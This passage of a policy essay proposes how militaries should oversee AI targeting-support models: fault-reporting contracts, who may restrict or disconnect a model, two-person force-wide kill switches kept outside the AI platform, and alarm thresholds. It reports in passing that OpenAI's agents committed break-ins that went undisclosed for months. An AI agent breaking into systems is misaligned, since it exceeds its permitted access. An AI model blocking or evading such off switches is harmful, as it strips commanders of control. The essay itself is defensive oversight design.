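An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's stated limits on how the military uses a model, but it does not remove hidden faults in the model. To help address those faults, contracts could require the supplier to report any fault within a few days of discovering it, give testers access to the model's internals, and provide a saved copy of each version for investigators. The deadline matters because OpenAI took months to discover or disclose some of its agents' break-ins.

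### How long it took to replace Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, but the work took about seven months. The Pentagon had alternatives to the model it had built into so many systems. Hegseth had told Anthropic that there were many other vendors, OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break, and Grok was already in military use.

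The Pentagon aims to bring in a new model within 30 days, but it recently needed about 210 days to remove one. A target for removal would be sensible too. The Pentagon could also require each staff to show once a year that it can work for a day without any one supplier's model. The test would also reveal where a model had become part of a system without anyone recording it.

### Who should be able to restrict a system

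No published American rule sets out which ranks may restrict a decision-support system, so the table below is a proposal. It gives the smallest powers to the people likely to notice a fault first, and requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The figures come from the fictional corps, and the fourth row assumes that 20 such cells use the same model.

| Who | What they may do alone | Cost of a mistake |
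|---|---|---|
| Any analyst | Refuse one piece of advice and raise an alarm | One target |
| Head of the targeting cell | Switch to extra review | About 45 targets a day |
| Corps commander | Disconnect the system in the corps | 270 targets a day |
| Force-wide duty officers | Block one version of the model everywhere | 5,400 targets a day |
| Supplier | Report a fault and recommend a restriction | None, until the force acts |

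The head of the cell should be able to impose the restriction without permission from above, because waiting for approval uses up the time the restriction is supposed to save. Junior officers in the opposing force at the National Training Center switch radio channels themselves for the same reason. A superior in the middle of an offensive will want the targets, which puts pressure on the cell to lift the restriction, so it should stand until a named higher commander overrides it in writing and accepts responsibility for the result.

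Because the cells share one model, someone also needs the authority to restrict it or switch it off across the whole force. The duty officers who hold that authority need to see alarms from every cell, and they should expect some to be false. If each of the 20 cells has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each day, the force will average one a day. Assuming false alarms are independent, four or more would occur on the same day less than 2 percent of the time, so four alarms in a day would be a reasonable threshold for warning every cell and starting to restrict the model.

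Suppliers are in the last row because they know their models best but also have their own interests. A company may find a fault before its customers do, but it should not be able to stop a military operation by itself. If a force runs its most important models on its own network, suppliers automatically lack that power.

### Protecting the switch

An off switch is also a target. An enemy who could forge an order to disconnect could shut down a system without subverting its model, and someone planning to seize power might want to disable the systems of units likely to resist. The order to disconnect should travel outside the AI platform, with the same authentication as any other important order, and no AI system should be able to issue or block it.

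Requiring two people to order a force-wide disconnection reduces the danger from insiders. If ten officers can each give the order alone, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of working for an enemy, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one of them does. If the order takes two officers, the chance that the enemy has enough of them falls to about 0.1 percent, though it would be higher if one recruit helped to bring in another. Two people also take longer to reach than one, so this rule suits the force-wide switch but not the head of a cell, whose mistakes do much less harm.

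A government can also misuse the power. The California court concluded that officials had invoked national security to punish a critic. The appeals court disagreed, but a force still needs a way to tell a security decision from a quarrel with a supplier. The supply chain laws offer a usable model, because they require the Pentagon to state in writing, before it excludes a product, why exclusion is necessary and why less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 also gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though both can be delayed in urgent cases. In the California case, the government did not list in its record what less intrusive measures it had considered.

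Force-wide duty officers could follow the same procedure in reverse order. They would block the model first, then within a day send the evidence and a written explanation of why extra review would not have been enough to an officer who had no part in the decision. If they gave no reasons by the deadline, the block would neither continue nor end automatically, and that officer would decide whether to keep it.
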